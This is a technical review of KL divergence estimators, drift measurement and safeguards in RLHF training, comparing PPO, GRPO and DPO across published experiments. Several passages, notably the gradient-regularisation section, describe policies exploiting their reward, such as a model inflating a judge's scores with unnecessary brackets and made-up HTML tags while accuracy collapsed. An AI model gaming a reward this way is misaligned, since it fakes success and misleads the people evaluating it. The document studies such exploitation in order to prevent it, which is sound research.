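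The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The training algorithm, a simpler relative of PPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same problem. Using k1 in the loss made training unstable for both models at several values of β. Shah and colleagues suggest that the term, though zero on average, added enough noise to disrupt training. Using k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value of β.

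They then compared the two stable versions, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, at β = 0.05. With k1 in the reward, Qwen scored an average of 6% higher on two mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama scored 16% higher in mathematics and 4% higher on the science questions. In a further test, Qwen also did better with k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, than with k3 in the loss alone.

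Some of that advantage may come from a weaker effective penalty rather than a more accurate gradient. The same β restrains the policy to different degrees in the two versions, as the second example in the table shows, and scores in these experiments fell as β rose. Earlier results in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) are consistent with this explanation. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same mathematics problems at β = 0.001, and the correct gradient and k3 in the loss reached similar rewards at a given KL. The gradient error mattered much more when the two policies were far apart. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising KL, k3 in the loss barely reduced the KL, while the correct gradient reduced it steadily.

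Tang and Munos also show that k2, the only biased estimate of the three, gives the correct gradient when used in the loss, at least for a single draw such as one token. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) suggests that GRPO's form of the penalty may come from treating it as a number to estimate and overlooking its role as a loss.

### Complications in GRPO and with older answers

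Moving k1 into the reward may not be enough to fix GRPO, which subtracts the average reward for a prompt and divides by the standard deviation. If every answer to a problem is correct, the rewards are equal and the policy should learn nothing from them. Subtracting a KL penalty makes the rewards differ slightly, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns those differences into full-sized advantages, however small β is. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, predicted that this placement would cause trouble and observed a collapse. Shah and colleagues' main algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation, which may be why their runs avoided it.

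Differentiating each token's KL penalty separately also ignores an early token's effect on what the policy writes next, and therefore on the KL of later tokens. Yao and colleagues instead calculate GRPO's advantages from the reward alone, then subtract a penalty for the log-ratios of the current token and all later ones. In their main large-model experiment on mathematics, the model trained this way solved more problems within 16 attempts and drifted less than one trained with the usual loss penalty.

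All three estimates are meant for text generated by the current policy, so answers from an older version cause further errors. None of Shah and colleagues' four versions has an exact gradient in that case. In tests on arithmetic puzzles where generation ran well behind training, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss still stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how to weight each estimate to make the gradient exact again.

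*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the paper on an open-weight model, changes the GRPO penalty for both reasons. If the reference policy gives a token a probability of 10% and the current policy gives it 0.1%, r is 100, and k3 in the loss pushes the token's probability back up with a weight of 99. The paper reports that such weights made updates noisy and training unstable. Its fix is to multiply k3 by the token's current probability divided by its probability when the answer was generated, and differentiate the product. On fresh answers, this restores the missing part of the gradient and reduces the weight from 99 to log 100, or about 4.6.

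The best KL estimate to use can depend on the type of model. Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens across the whole answer instead of writing from left to right, so Ou, Han and colleagues had to estimate KL for whole answers in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025). On Sudoku puzzles, training collapsed with k1, stagnated with k3 and was stable only with k2. They attribute k3's failure to its exponential term, which becomes extreme when the log-ratio covers a whole answer.

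### Measuring drift in DPO

Averaging the log-ratios that DPO training code calculates for the preferred and rejected answers does not estimate KL, because the trained policy did not generate those answers. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a function that calculates k3, the result estimates neither reverse nor forward KL when the tokens come from any source other than the trained policy.

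The earlier DPO example shows how large the error can be. The dataset compared answers A and B, but one of the two policies with the same loss gave 98% of its probability to C. Its true KL from the reference policy is 4.42 nats. Averaging over A and B leaves out C and gives a k1 of −3.9, even though KL can't be negative, and a k3 of 47.7.

To measure reverse KL, a developer has to save checkpoints, generate answers to a set of prompts with each one, and calculate the probability of those answers under both the checkpoint and the reference policy. The sampling settings must match those used to calculate the probabilities, because a low temperature or a rule that excludes unlikely tokens changes the distribution of answers. The measurement can take little extra compute. In Amini and colleagues' test, one answer to each of 512 prompts was enough to estimate the average KL to within about 2%,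 although longer and more varied answers may require more samples.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the number of samples. A policy can stay close to the reference on prompts like those in the preference data but drift on others, so the prompt set should include tasks that the training was not meant to change. Sampled answers also let people or a separate judge assess quality. The DPO loss does not measure quality, and losses from runs with different values of β cannot be used to compare the quality of their policies.

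### Warning signs

No single reading identifies a problem with certainty. The last column of this table separates experimental results from practical experience.

| Reading | Likely meaning | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward rises while held-out quality is flat or falls | Reward exploitation | Experiments with human judges and gold reward models |
| KL accelerates | Updates keep pushing in one direction; the penalty may be too weak or the learning rate too high | Experiments for the pattern, practice for the remedy |
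| KL is flat while the DPO margin grows | Saturation, or drift on prompts outside the KL sample | One set of experiments, with indirect evidence |
| Answers keep getting longer | Exploitation of a length bias | Experiments |
| Answers suddenly become short or incomplete | Collapse of the policy | Observations from PPO runs |
| Entropy falls steeply or keeps rising | Repetitive answers in the first case, increasingly random ones in the second | Mostly practice |
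| Gradient norm stays at its cap | Updates are too aggressive | Practice |
| Preferred answers lose log-probability | Likelihood displacement, which may be harmless | Experiments |

The first reading is the most direct evidence of exploitation because it is the only one that includes a measure of quality. It still depends on a judge that the policy has not learned to exploit.

Accelerating KL is normal in PPO runs without a KL penalty, such as those of Gao and colleagues, but it is more worrying late in a run with one. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length in RLHF, reports that KL usually declined in the second half of PPO runs with a penalty coefficient of 0.04. By then the policy had already raised its reward, and the penalty pulled it back towards the reference.

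Unusually long or short answers can signal trouble. The collapsed policy in Zheng and colleagues' PPO runs wrote longer answers, and some of them scored far above the rest. In *A Long Way to Go*, a policy trained on technical questions tended to write answers of seemingly unlimited length. In the PPO failures in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), by contrast, the models suddenly refused to answer or broke off mid-sentence, and the reward dropped sharply. The value model's loss rose before the collapse or at the same time, so it may give an earlier warning than the answers do.

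Entropy measures how unpredictable the policy's next token is. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, advises that entropy should start high enough to allow exploration and should not grow out of control later. Low entropy is not always a fault. Shah and colleagues measured lower entropy with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, yet k1 in the reward scored higher.

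Developers commonly cap the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, as a safeguard separate from PPO's clipping of probability ratios. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends lowering the learning rate if the norm is constantly at the cap. This practical rule concerns step size, whereas Ackermann and colleagues regularise the gradient to reduce reward exploitation.

A drop in the preferred answers' log-probability during DPO is harmless only if the answers that gain probability are just as good, so it is useful to check which answers those are.

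### Why no KL threshold carries over

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats a KL above 15 nats as a sign that the learning rate is far too high. If that figure is per answer, it equals 0.05 nats per token for a 300-token answer and 0.0075 for a 2,000-token one. A limit that is loose for short replies could therefore stop a reasoning model's training almost immediately, because its answers are much longer.

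*Reinforcement Learning* gives a much smaller figure, warning that training may be unstable when KL exceeds 0.01. That KL compares the policy that generated the answers with the one being updated, so it measures how stale the data are, not total drift. Applying the 0.01 limit to total drift would prevent almost all learning. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) plots the two KLs separately for its PPO runs, using the first as a sign of stability and the second to measure deviation from the initial model.

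Even with the same units and reference policy, how much KL is harmful depends on the reward model, as Gao and colleagues found, and on the task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that some domains, including mathematics, can do better with a weak KL penalty or none. This is plausible where a rule can check the answer and large changes in the policy are less likely to exploit the score.

The relationship between KL and reward can also vary between runs in the same setting. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty strength and found that runs with a higher final KL did not always have a higher reward score, which it attributes to considerable noise in training. A developer can still set a provisional KL limit by having independent judges rate checkpoints from several pilot runs and noting the range of KL in which quality peaks. A new reward model, a different mix of prompts or much longer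 answers would make that range outdated.

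## Which method does better in direct comparisons?

PPO and DPO have each beaten the other in published comparisons. Much of the disagreement comes from how carefully researchers tuned PPO and whether they trained DPO on a fixed set of answers or on new ones sampled during training. Few studies compared the methods at equal KL divergence from the reference policy, so a method may have scored higher only because it moved further from that policy.

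### DPO's early lead

The first comparison, in 2023, controlled for KL. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and supplied the true reward. They ran 22 training runs across several methods, with four values of β for DPO and target KLs of 3 to 12 nats per answer for PPO. Every 100 steps, they measured the policy's average reward and its KL from the reference policy. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL.

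DPO also beat PPO runs that trained directly on the classifier's score. Those runs had no reward errors to exploit, so PPO must have lost because it gained less reward for each nat of KL. Gao and colleagues similarly found that PPO needed much more KL than best-of-n sampling. The task suited DPO, though, because a single classifier labelled every pair, so the labels had none of the disagreement found among human annotators.

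The tests on harder tasks compared quality without matching KL. For Reddit summaries, both methods started from the same supervised version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At each method's best sampling temperature, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People who compared the two directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had seen in preference training, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's. PPO was more sensitive to the sampling temperature. At high temperatures, which make unlikely tokens more common, its summaries could become as poor as the base model's.

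Rafailov and colleagues had no adequate PPO model for dialogue. They could not get a public one to outperform the base version of Pythia-2.8B, so they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough substitute. DPO did about as well as this substitute or better, but that is only weak evidence about how DPO compares with PPO itself.

### PPO after tuning

The 2024 paper *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* examines why DPO often led academic benchmarks while ChatGPT and Claude relied on reward models and reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues suspected that the academic versions of PPO were poorly tuned.

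They first trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better in 42% of direct comparisons, DPO's better in 30%, and the rest as ties. A reward model not used in training gave average scores of 0.532 to the supervised model, 0.611 to DPO and 0.718 to PPO.

PPO's lead was larger in programming, where automated tests could check each answer and there was little reward error to exploit. The researchers compared PPO with iterative DPO on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. Iterative DPO alternates between generating new answers and training on pairs made from them. The table shows the share of problems that Code Llama 34B solved with at least one of five programs. Each of the last three rows adds one change to the row above.

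| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| PPO with normalised advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| PPO with larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| PPO with a slowly updated reference policy | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

The researchers would have concluded that iterative DPO was far better than PPO if they had used only the first version of PPO, and the opposite if they had used only the last. Tuning mattered much less in dialogue, where the basic version of PPO already scored 0.706.

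The results also depended on model size. With Code Llama 7B, the supervised model solved 30.0% of the introductory problems, PPO solved slightly fewer (29.4%), and iterative DPO solved 20.9%. PPO's advantage over DPO in this test therefore came partly from lowering performance less.

Offline DPO solved none of the test problems in CodeContests, a harder dataset, while the supervised model solved 15.2% and PPO solved 22.4%. The researchers had trained the DPO model for one epoch on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and afterwards it often wrote meaningless code. This is a severe case of harmful drift without a reward model.

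Xu and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal KL. Their last change to PPO made the reference policy follow the trained policy, which allowed the trained policy to move further from where it began. Part of PPO's final lead may therefore come from being allowed a larger KL divergence. Extra drift can help in programming, because passing the tests is close to what the developer wants.

### Fresh answers and negative gradients

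PPO and DPO differ in so many ways that a direct comparison cannot show which difference matters. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) separately varied whether the training answers came from the current policy and whether training used a negative gradient, an update that directly lowers the probability of a poor answer. PPO produces negative gradients from negative advantages, and DPO produces them from rejected answers.

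| | Only raises good answers | Also lowers poor answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | Supervised training on preferred answers | DPO, IPO |
| Fresh answers | Repeated training on the best of n answers | PPO, GRPO, online DPO |

Tajwar and colleagues tested whether fresh answers help PPO by varying how many answers it generated before each round of updates. With a large batch, the later updates use answers from an outdated policy. The tasks were artificial, and the true reward depended only on an answer's length. Fresher answers led to faster learning and a higher true reward when the best answers were much shorter than the reference policy's usual ones, but made little difference when the best length was already typical of that policy.

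The reward model in these runs was trained on a fixed set of comparisons, so fresh answers helped without any new preference labels. They can help because the reward model may generalise correctly to answers outside the dataset.

Old answers did less harm when PPO just trained on each of them several times. Eight gradient steps per batch worked about as well as one, which the researchers attribute to clipping. Repeated training on the best of n answers, which has no clipping, improved with two steps per batch but got worse with many more.

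To test negative gradients on fixed datasets, the researchers compared DPO with supervised training on the preferred answers alone. DPO did better on the tasks whose best answers were unusual for the reference policy, and the two methods tied on the task whose best answers were typical. DPO also gained much more gold reward on two ordinary preference datasets, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback.

A simpler experiment isolated the effect of the negative gradient, which lowers the probability of rejected sequences. The policy generated ten-token sequences from a vocabulary of 100, and the researchers knew the exact reward of every sequence. Supervised training on the best samples did worse than IPO, but matched it when the researchers added a negative gradient. The negative gradient therefore accounted for IPO's advantage, although it also increased KL divergence from the reference policy.

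Tajwar and colleagues use the direction of KL divergence to explain both ingredients. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL from the trained policy to the optimal one. A policy can make the reverse KL small by concentrating on one group of good answers. Supervised training minimises forward KL, which is large if the policy neglects any group of good answers. Supervised training therefore spreads probability more widely and moves towards the best answers more slowly. Tajwar and colleagues show that DPO-style losses also concentrate probability, without directly minimising reverse KL.

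Online DPO, which combines fresh answers with negative gradients, did best on the length tasks where the best answers were unusual. With a reward model ranking the answers, it learned faster than offline DPO or PPO and ended with a higher true reward. PPO also uses fresh answers and negative gradients, so the difference between it and online DPO must have another cause. The researchers suggest that direct comparisons within a batch provide a stronger and less noisy signal. They caution that online DPO will not always beat PPO, and length is a much simpler goal than helpfulness.

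### Does DPO stop improving because its data are old?

If fresh answers let DPO improve past its usual plateau, the loss alone cannot cause that plateau. The length experiments support this view, as do Xu and colleagues' dialogue results. Iterative DPO raised the separate reward model's score from 0.611 to 0.678, closing about 63% of the gap to PPO. The improvement was smaller in direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, where PPO's lead shrank from 12 percentage points to 8.

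In their safety experiments, the researchers followed DPO over four rounds, aiming to train a Llama 2 7B model to put safety ahead of helpfulness. They measured both qualities with separate evaluation models and scored helpfulness relative to Beaver, a public model trained on related data.

| Training | Safe answers | Relative helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO from a general supervised model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
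| Offline DPO after supervised training on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, second round | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the general supervised model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
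| PPO after supervised training on safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Fresh answers removed the limit on safety within two rounds but did not improve helpfulness. Changing which old pairs were used also had large effects. With pairs of two unsafe answers removed, offline DPO was more helpful than PPO from the general supervised model, but far less safe. Which method ranks higher therefore depends on the dataset and on how much weight the judge gives to helpfulness and safety.

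*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that PPO is sensitive to errors in the reward model, and DPO to a reference policy that does not match the source of the data. In the table, supervised training on safe answers did raise DPO's safety by 16 percentage points and PPO's by almost nothing, but PPO was already near 100%. Helpfulness rose by 2.57 points for DPO and 2.78 for PPO, so PPO also benefited from a better starting point.

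Each round of iterative DPO in these experiments used fresh data and also made the latest policy the new reference, so the results don't isolate the effect of fresh data. Resetting the reference returns every margin to zero, which would make a saturated gradient larger again even on old pairs. It also allows more drift, much as a smaller β would. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test each change on its own.

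The programming results suggest that stale data were not the whole problem. Iterative DPO trained on new answers with almost perfect labels from automated tests, yet it did worse than the supervised model at every model size. On CodeContests it solved 3.2% of the problems, compared with zero for offline DPO and 15.2% for the supervised model. One possible reason is that its APPS pairs were only partly fresh. The model wrote five programs for each problem, and when none was correct, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. On the hardest problems, DPO often trained on a correct program from the dataset paired with a failed one from the model. PPO could reinforce a correct program only after the model had generated one.

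With fresh data, online DPO policies can also exploit their judge, a risk that offline DPO avoids. This happened in Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing experiments.

### Which method moves further from its starting point?

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) appears to reverse the common description, since it found drift with DPO but little with PPO. It tracked the opinions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models expressed during training. At each checkpoint, the model answered 550 questions five times each, covering 11 topics such as immigration and the death penalty. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or took no side.

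Supervised fine-tuning set most of these opinions. Preference training on UltraFeedback or Anthropic's comparisons changed them relatively little with either method, because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets usually take similar positions and differ mainly in style.

The researchers then built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer in favour of a position and one against. They trained one set of models to prefer the supporting answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows how this changed the stance of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers on immigration. The model had already had supervised training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations. SimPO is an offline relative of DPO that has no reference policy and sets a target for the margin.

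| Method | Learning rate | Rise in support when pairs favoured it | Rise in opposition when pairs favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 points | 8 points |
| SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 points | 2 points |
| DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 53 points | 46 points |

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty and found that weakening the penalty allowed more change. But DPO's learning rate was 20 times PPO's. SimPO used the same low learning rate as PPO and also changed much less than DPO, even though it has no reference policy to limit its drift, so the learning rate could explain much of the difference between PPO and DPO. The researchers did not match KL across methods, so their results cannot show which method would have changed opinions more for the same total drift.

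Another set of runs contradicts the claim that PPO preserves opinions. Supervised training on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers written by a language model, had left these models inclined to support most positions. When the preference pairs favoured opposition, PPO increased opposition more than DPO did on 8 of the 11 topics. On economic and social policy, opposition rose 54 points with PPO and 31 with DPO. However, the paper reports identical changes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen3 4B, so at least one set is almost certainly a mistake.

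The paper's account of β also contradicts the DPO objective, which implies that a smaller β allows more movement away from the reference policy. Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller β keeps DPO closer to the reference policy, and that their own test of several values confirms this. Kruzhilov's dead zone is an exception to the theory, but it matters mainly with plain SGD or a very small β, and the standard runs here used β = 0.1. If the test did find less drift at small β, the cause was the optimisation rather than the objective.

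They also suggest that DPO's gradient is strongest when the reference policy already favours the preferred answer, but every pair starts with the same weight, whatever probabilities the reference policy gives its answers. A simpler explanation for DPO's partial success against existing opinions is that the effect of a given change in log-odds depends on the starting probability. Adding 3 nats to the log-odds raises a position's probability from 40% to 93%, but from 5% to only 51%.

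In *Beyond Importance Sampling*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data with PPO, GRPO and their own method, RGPO, using three random seeds for each. RGPO's final KL from the reference policy was 16% lower than PPO's and 53% lower than GRPO's, so GRPO's KL was about 1.8 times PPO's. They describe DPO's drift as low and attribute this to its offline training.

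Offline training alone does not prevent drift. The DPO runs that Rafailov and colleagues studied in 2024 were also offline, and some drifted far enough to lose quality. A run's final KL also depends on its β, learning rate and length, so results from one set-up cannot be used to rank the methods in general. Sun and colleagues were also promoting RGPO, and they measured success by an automated reward model's score.

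### Which method is more stable?

The usual result on stability was reversed in a small task with a strict output format. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into two numbers that control a loudspeaker. The reward was an estimate of how much people would like each setting, based on about 90,000 listener judgements. The researchers tested the models on a type of request that was absent from training, and the table shows how often the output had the required format.

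| Method and model size | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 0.5 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GRPO, 1.5 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO, 0.5 billion | 0% | 47% | 81% | 98% |
| DPO, 1.5 billion | 0% | 0% | 69% | 10% |

Stylianou and colleagues conclude that DPO is fragile when β is low because its loss does not supervise outputs outside the compared pairs. GRPO generated its own outputs during training, and these received the lowest possible reward, −1, whenever they broke the required format. GRPO could therefore correct new kinds of mistakes as they appeared, while DPO could learn only from mistakes in its dataset.

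However, the results for β = 0 are not evidence of drift. At that value the DPO loss is log 2 for every policy and has no gradient, so training by the published formula would leave the model unchanged. The zeros might come from an untrained model failing on a short prompt. The larger model's 10% at β = 1 also shows that a high β does not reliably solve the problem.

The comparison shows how much a direct penalty for broken output can help an on-policy method. It is weaker evidence about PPO with a learned reward model, because the reward here was a fixed function of two numbers, which a language model has few ways to exploit. The same β also has different effects in the two methods, and the study did not match them on KL divergence.

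The researchers then applied DPO to models that GRPO had already trained, using pairs drawn largely from those models' own outputs. At β = 1, the larger model kept the format in 78% to 100% of cases, compared with 10% when DPO started from the original model. DPO used the same loss both times, so the improvement must come from the better starting point and more suitable data.

The extra DPO stage did not reliably improve the settings themselves. On a scale where 1 is the setting listeners liked best, it raised the larger model's score from 0.52 to 0.60 in the best case, and four repeats of the best configuration averaged 0.58. But it lowered the score in six of the ten combinations of model size and number of sampled answers that the researchers tried.

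## Which ways of limiting drift work, and what do they cost?

The choice of safeguard can matter as much as the choice of training method. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with a model judge and no safeguard, its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. When they added a KL penalty, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.5%. With a rule-based checker instead of the judge, the penalty made almost no difference to this model's accuracy and lowered a smaller model's by 8 percentage points.

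### Fixed and adaptive KL penalties

The simplest safeguard in PPO or GRPO is a KL penalty with a constant β. It discourages the policy from moving far from the reference policy toward answers that the reward model overrates, and it can also steady training. However, the developer has to keep the reference policy in memory and run it on every generated answer. The right β is also hard to find, because the same value does not always produce the same drift. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs.

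To make such runs comparable, they let β vary. At each step, a controller compares the measured KL with a target:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

One of their experiments used a target of 8 nats. Suppose the measured KL is 12 and β is 0.05. The KL is 50% above the target, but the clip limits e to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, to 0.051. If the KL stays that high, β doubles after 35 steps. The limit stops a single noisy reading from changing the penalty much, but it makes the controller slow to respond to a sudden jump.

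A KL controller can also cause the reward to fall. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes PPO training in which the KL coefficient β started at 0.05. The policy moved so far from the reference model that the KL penalty outweighed the reward, and the reward began to fall partway through training. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward at a much higher KL. Both rewards came from the reward model used in training, so the higher reward is weak evidence of better answers.

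The developer still has to choose a target and often a starting β. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) tried starting values from 0.2 to 0.4 and discarded every run that ended above a KL of 20. It reports that higher KL values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from the same course on RLHF, Lambert reports that developers have since returned to a small constant β or dropped the penalty.

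*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. No choice of β removes this limitation.

### Stopping at a KL budget

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping, so a developer might instead end the run when KL reaches a set budget. This leaves no β to tune, avoids the gradient errors that a badly placed KL estimate can introduce, and saves compute. The developer still needs pilot runs and independent judges to set the budget, but it can be rough because the peak in Gao and colleagues' formula is broad.

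But stopping early does not always replace a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues used early stopping in all their runs on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, and chose the stopping point by the win rate during training. A 3-billion-parameter model still had a higher win rate with a KL penalty (52.8%) than without one (44.2%). Stopping also does not help a run that becomes unstable before it reaches the budget.

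### Moving the reference policy forward

As a policy improves, the penalty for its distance from the original model can grow until it blocks further progress. One remedy is to periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. Ackermann and colleagues tested these reference resets on Reddit summaries, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model for evaluation. The table shows how often the gold model rated the policy's summary higher than the one in the dataset.

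| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| DPO with resets | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |

In theory, repeated resets lead to the same optimum as a smaller β. But when the researchers varied β for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no single value matched the resets. They attribute this to how training proceeded between resets. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm fell and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers, so the next round could start from a region where the scores were more reliable.

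Resets only work if training continues well after the reward has stopped rising, so they need many more gradient steps. Their benefit also depended on the task. On AlpacaFarm, resets did about as well as a fixed penalty for the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models, but worse for the 3-billion-parameter model (49.2% compared with 52.8%). Each reset also allows more total drift.

### Gradient regularisation

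Ackermann and colleagues then tried to lower the gradient norm directly. They argue that reward exploitation often leads to sharp peaks in the proxy reward. If true quality changes gradually, two very similar answers cannot differ much in quality, so if the reward model gives them very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. A policy that exploits such an error is on a narrow peak, where a small change in its parameters would sharply lower its score.

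Suppose the scores of two similar answers differ by more than K, while their true rewards can differ by at most D, which is smaller than K. The Bradley-Terry loss of the reward model then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2 · ( σ(K) − σ(D) )² · P

where P is the chance that two answers sampled from the policy form such a pair. With K = 2, D = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess loss is at least 0.013. A policy on a flatter peak produces fewer of these pairs, which lowers this minimum error.

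The method subtracts a multiple of ‖g‖² from the objective, where g is the gradient of the average proxy reward. Differentiating this penalty exactly would require second derivatives. The researchers instead calculate g, shift the parameters θ a small distance h along it, and calculate the gradient again:

gradient of ½‖g‖² ≈ ( g(θ + h·g) − g(θ) ) / h

Both calculations use the same generated answers. Doing both lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in the mathematics runs, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step became about 1% longer. The method adds two settings, the strength of the penalty and the size of h, and the results were not very sensitive to either.

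The runs with a model judge provide the clearest evidence. Without a safeguard, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy collapsed and the gradient norm increased. The table compares final accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Reward and policy size | Before training | No safeguard | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
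|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The gradient penalty also beat the KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, where a learned reward model gave the scores. For the smallest model, the win rate was 18.5% with the gradient penalty and 16.9% with the KL penalty. The rates were 29.2% and 27.6% for the middle model, and 59.2% and 52.8% for the largest. The researchers tuned the strength of each penalty at each size, so poor tuning of the KL penalty is unlikely to explain the difference. The advantage was larger when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, reference resets did slightly better.

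The theory fits language models only loosely. It assumes continuous actions and a policy with normally distributed noise, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens. It also needs a measure of distance under which similar answers have similar quality, but in mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues note that if a reward model had broad, flat regions of error, the method might encourage exploitation. They know of no such reward model, but a judge that overrates every answer written in a certain style would be a plausible example. The largest model they tested had 3 billion parameters, so the method's value for much larger models is unknown.

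### Why some developers drop the KL penalty

When a reliable rule checks the answers, the policy has fewer errors in the reward to exploit, and a KL penalty may mainly slow down learning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites developers who consider the penalty too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a penalty nor a reference policy.

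Drift can stay limited even without a KL penalty. Lambert shows a GRPO run with β = 0 in which the reward rose over about a million answers, while KL rose at first and then fluctuated. He also cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that among the policies that solve a new task, on-policy training tends to reach those closest to the original model. In their experiments, forward KL on the new task predicted almost exactly how much the model forgot about older tasks.

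Another argument against the penalty comes from training agents that use tools. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and training often continues while it works. Lambert thinks the main danger is then drift from the policy that generated the data. Methods such as DPPO address this drift directly, whereas a penalty on distance from the original model does not.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to carry out tasks in a command-line terminal. Lambert, a co-author, reports that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses none. Training was stable below 5 turns and increasingly unstable beyond 10. The team used DPPO, higher numerical precision in the output layer and more answers per task, and improved the isolated environments in which the agent's commands run. Reducing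 noise from this infrastructure could determine whether a run collapsed at 300 steps or trained smoothly to 1,000.

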